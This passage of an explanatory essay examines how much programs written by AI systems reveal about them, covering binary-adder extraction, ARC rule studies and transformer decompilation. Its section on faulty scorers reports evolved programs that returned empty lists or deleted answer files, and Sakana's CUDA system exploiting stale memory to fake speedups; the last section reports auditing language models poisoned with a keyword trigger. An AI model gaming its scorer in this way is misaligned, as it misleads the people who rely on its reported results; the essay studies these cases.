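is in the spec*, argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. This is manageable for a grid puzzle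 or a sorting function, but nobody knows how to state in formal logic that a program gives good advice.

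## How much of a system's reasoning its programs reveal

Reading and formal proof can establish a lot about a finished program, but much less about the system that wrote it. How much an inspector can learn therefore depends on whether that system is still needed once the program exists.

### A frozen program and a model that keeps writing

In the simpler arrangement, people inspect a program, freeze it and run it without the neural network that helped to produce it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, give a very small example. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and their system, MIPS, turned it into Python code, simplified here:

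```
b = 0
for each pair of bits c, d:
    output b ^ c ^ d
    b = 1 if at least two of b, c, d are 1, otherwise 0
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The loop starts with the lowest bit of each number. To add 3 and 1, it first gets 1 and 1, outputs 0 and sets `b` to 1. Next it gets 1 and 0, outputs 0 and leaves `b` at 1. Then it gets 0 and 0 and outputs 1, so the result is 100 in binary, or 4. The variable `b` is the carry from school arithmetic, although MIPS didn't label it that way. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The code doesn't show how training arrived at this method, but that doesn't affect future sums, because the program computes them without the network.

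In the other arrangement, a model keeps writing new programs as it works. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-style puzzles presented as images. At medium reasoning effort, it solved 5.6% of them without Python and 29.2% with it. Models with access to Python often used image-processing libraries to help recover the grid from the image. An inspector could read such a script and check, for example, whether it counted the columns correctly. But the script, like the five-line program in the first section, doesn't show what its proposer would write for the next puzzle.

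The rule a model states for a puzzle can be a poor guide to the rule it will state on its next attempt at the same puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran three models three times each on 48 test inputs, without Python, and sorted the models' stated rules into broad categories. The rule stayed in the same category across all three runs only 54 to 56% of the time.

Some systems, such as AlphaEvolve, need language models only during the search. Google can then freeze the winning program and run it alone. This doesn't work for ARC, where every puzzle needs a new program. Nearly every program-writing system that did well on ARC's puzzles and games used a language model throughout. AlexNot also writes a new program for each puzzle and has no hidden proposer, but it scores far lower.

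### Right answers from unintended rules

If a model stays in use, it matters whether it gets its answers for the reasons people expect. Beger and colleagues studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". They asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for an answer and the rule behind it, and compared the rules with the ones the puzzle designers intended. They also had rules from people who had solved the puzzles in an earlier study.

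In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and output the second smallest of them. For an invented row `3 5 8`, both rules give 5. For `5 3 8`, the intended rule gives 3, but Claude's still gives 5. The digits stand for colors, so their numerical order should be irrelevant.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that came with each kind of rule. The models received the grids as numbers and could use Python.

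| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the demonstrations | Rule that doesn't fit the demonstrations | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini, and 19% from Claude, came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure for people was 7%, or 9% excluding rules that nobody could classify. The comparison isn't quite fair, since people saw colored pictures and had no digits to exploit. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

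An unintended rule can fit every demonstration, but it is much less reliable than the intended one. The study's figures imply that o3 got 96% of puzzles right when it stated the intended rule and only 55% when it stated an unintended one that fitted the demonstrations. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. This is good evidence that reading a rule is worthwhile, because a person who understands the puzzle can often tell the two kinds of rule apart, even though both give the right output on every demonstration.

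A stated rule reveals a model's reasoning only if the model used that rule to reach its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the accompanying answer in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the answer was correct. This is encouraging, but a model could find an answer some other way and then write a rule to fit it. When a program produces the answer itself, the program shows how the answer follows from the rule.

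Stated rules can also show that a model understands more than its score suggests. When o3 worked from pictures with Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of puzzles but got only 29% right. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. Many of the errors came from misreading the picture, such as getting the grid size wrong.

Another advantage of a correct program is that it applies the same rule to every test input. In a follow-up study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each and had models predict the output grids directly. The best model got 63% of the test inputs right on average, but every model solved all ten for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of the failures are probably slips in writing out a grid, which a program would also avoid.

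Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of puzzles clustered more by the operation required, such as recoloring or moving an object, than by concepts such as "inside and outside". A model may therefore group puzzles differently from the people who designed them, even when it gets the answers right.

### Color names that nobody supplied

Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's color names in its reasoning, mentioned earlier, revealed the model's prior exposure to ARC. ARC Prize quotes "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" from that reasoning. A program written by the model might have contained only the numbers, which any solver would use, so a reader could have understood all of the code without suspecting that exposure.

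In a small test of how much models depend on the usual digits, Beger and colleagues replaced all ten with symbols, such as `!` for 0 and `?` for 1, which leaves the puzzles unchanged. Over two runs on the public evaluation sets, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks with the usual digits, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Giving the model unfamiliar puzzles in both notations would help separate the two explanations.

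The five-line program from the first section would pass this test if somebody also replaced the 2 in its last line, because it treats colors as labels and never compares their numeric values. Code that did compare them would be fairly easy to spot, since it would have a line that sorts the colors or looks for the largest one. Code can therefore expose a shortcut in the solution, but it is much less likely to show what the proposer has memorized.

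### Programs that exploit a faulty scorer

Evolutionary search can find programs that score well without doing the job. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a system was supposed to repair a sorting program, but the test only checked that no item in the output was out of order, so the system produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and the evolved program deleted the file and output nothing.

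Anyone who reads a sorting program that returns an empty list will notice the problem, but the error in a more recent case was harder to spot. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster routines for graphics processors. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users soon reran one routine, supposedly 150 times faster, and found it about three times slower than the original. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pasted its code into a language model and asked what was wrong, and it identified an error within seconds.

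Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. A routine could skip part of the calculation and return memory that still held the right answers from an earlier run of the original program. Fast code often reserves memory without clearing it, so the line that did this would look harmless to someone who hadn't also read the evaluation code.

Supporters of readable programs can fairly point out that outsiders found the fault quickly because they had the code. With a neural network, they could have measured that something was wrong but would have had no faulty line to find. However, Sakana had the same code and published the results anyway. People were suspicious because the speedups were implausibly large, and a false gain of 10% might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Timing the routine again was enough to disprove the claim, and would have worked equally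 well for a program that nobody could read.

Developers can delete a routine that exploits the scorer, but if they don't fix the scorer, the search may well produce another. In a system that keeps writing programs, fixing the scorer is therefore at least as important as reading the code.

### From a trained network to Python

Many of these worries would go away if people could turn the proposer itself into readable code. MIPS does something similar for very small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

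1. MIPS trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behavior unchanged.
3. It groups hidden states that are nearly identical. Each group becomes one state of a finite state machine, which is a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for every input.
4. It labels the states with bits or whole numbers, searches for short formulas that reproduce the table, and puts them into a Python loop.

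*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains the grouping of hidden states using a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. After two 1s, the hidden state can become indistinguishable from the initial one. When that happens, they count as the same state, and the network needs only two states for a list of any length.

For the labels, suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each value has the form

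$$1.5k + 0.2$$

where $k$ is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then use $k$ in the program instead of the original number. The hidden states of the binary adder formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, namely the output and the carry.

The second step, simplification, makes the extracted programs much easier to read. One network learned to add up the last five numbers in a list, and the programs extracted from it with and without simplification were both short and written in Python. The unsimplified program was hard to understand. It had five variables, three of which started at 198, −11 and 483, and updated them with lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The simplified program stored the last five numbers and added them.

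MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks. Michaud and colleagues left out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so this result measures how often extraction works after training has succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo, given a pair of example lists and three attempts at each task, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Today's language models would probably do much better, but MIPS is still interesting because it uses no human code as training data.

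The extraction failed when noise put wrong entries in the table, or when a network stored information as continuous quantities instead of distinct states, as happened when networks had to find the most common number in a list. These failures support Wei Dai's doubt about translating networks into something like the Linux kernel, although Michaud and colleagues think that adding variables with decimal places would probably help. The largest hidden state that any of the 62 tasks required had only 81 numbers.

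### What the successors can handle

Later systems have moved beyond recurrent networks, but only to models far smaller than a modern proposer. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) still uses recurrent networks and tests hidden states of 15 to 45 numbers. It also notes that a proof about the extracted program applies to the original network only under additional conditions, so people who want the proof's guarantee should normally run the program instead of the network.

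In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, into RASP, a small programming language with similar operations. They first translated each network almost literally, then removed every part that had little effect on the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the literal translation had 16,201,616 lines. The final program had three lines, which count the characters and give the highest score to the most common one.

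This worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow rules, such as correctly nested brackets). It failed for the networks that couldn't handle longer inputs. These results fit Furman's hypothesis that networks generalize when they have found a compact program, and they are better evidence for it than a single example such as modular addition.

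The programs are less exact than those from MIPS, however. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. The code can also leave unclear what a line does. In the program for sorting a list, one line applies a learned operation that no standard function could replace, and Huang and colleagues had to work out what it did by looking at sample inputs.

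The networks had up to four layers with a width of 256, which comes to roughly

$$4 \times 12 \times 256^2 \approx 3.1 \text{ million}$$

weights, not counting those that represent the input and output symbols. The open language model behind Frieder's ARC agents had 176 billion parameters, more than 50,000 times as many. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. They consider it more plausible that it contains small programs for particular jobs, such as copying earlier text.

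Large language models can now do some of this translation. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a network with 20,486 weights that plays Breakout. Without running the network, each model wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translation also showed that the network ignores the bricks. It only predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

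But Astra had written this network itself, by planning a strategy and encoding it in weights. Only 815 of the weights were not zero, and many of the units acted as simple switches, so the network was already much like a program. Astra did less well on networks that Goworek and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it correctly located the nine holes, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it and missed the action that whacks it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likewise describes one model as reading weights by combining local arithmetic with prior guesses, rather than by tracing how the network works.

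Goworek and colleagues also tried an audit of small language models with 190 million parameters, some of which they had trained to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They asked Astra to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights, without running any code. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten runs. When it came only at the end, Astra was right in seven runs out of ten, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or worked out that the poisoned model would produce gibberish.
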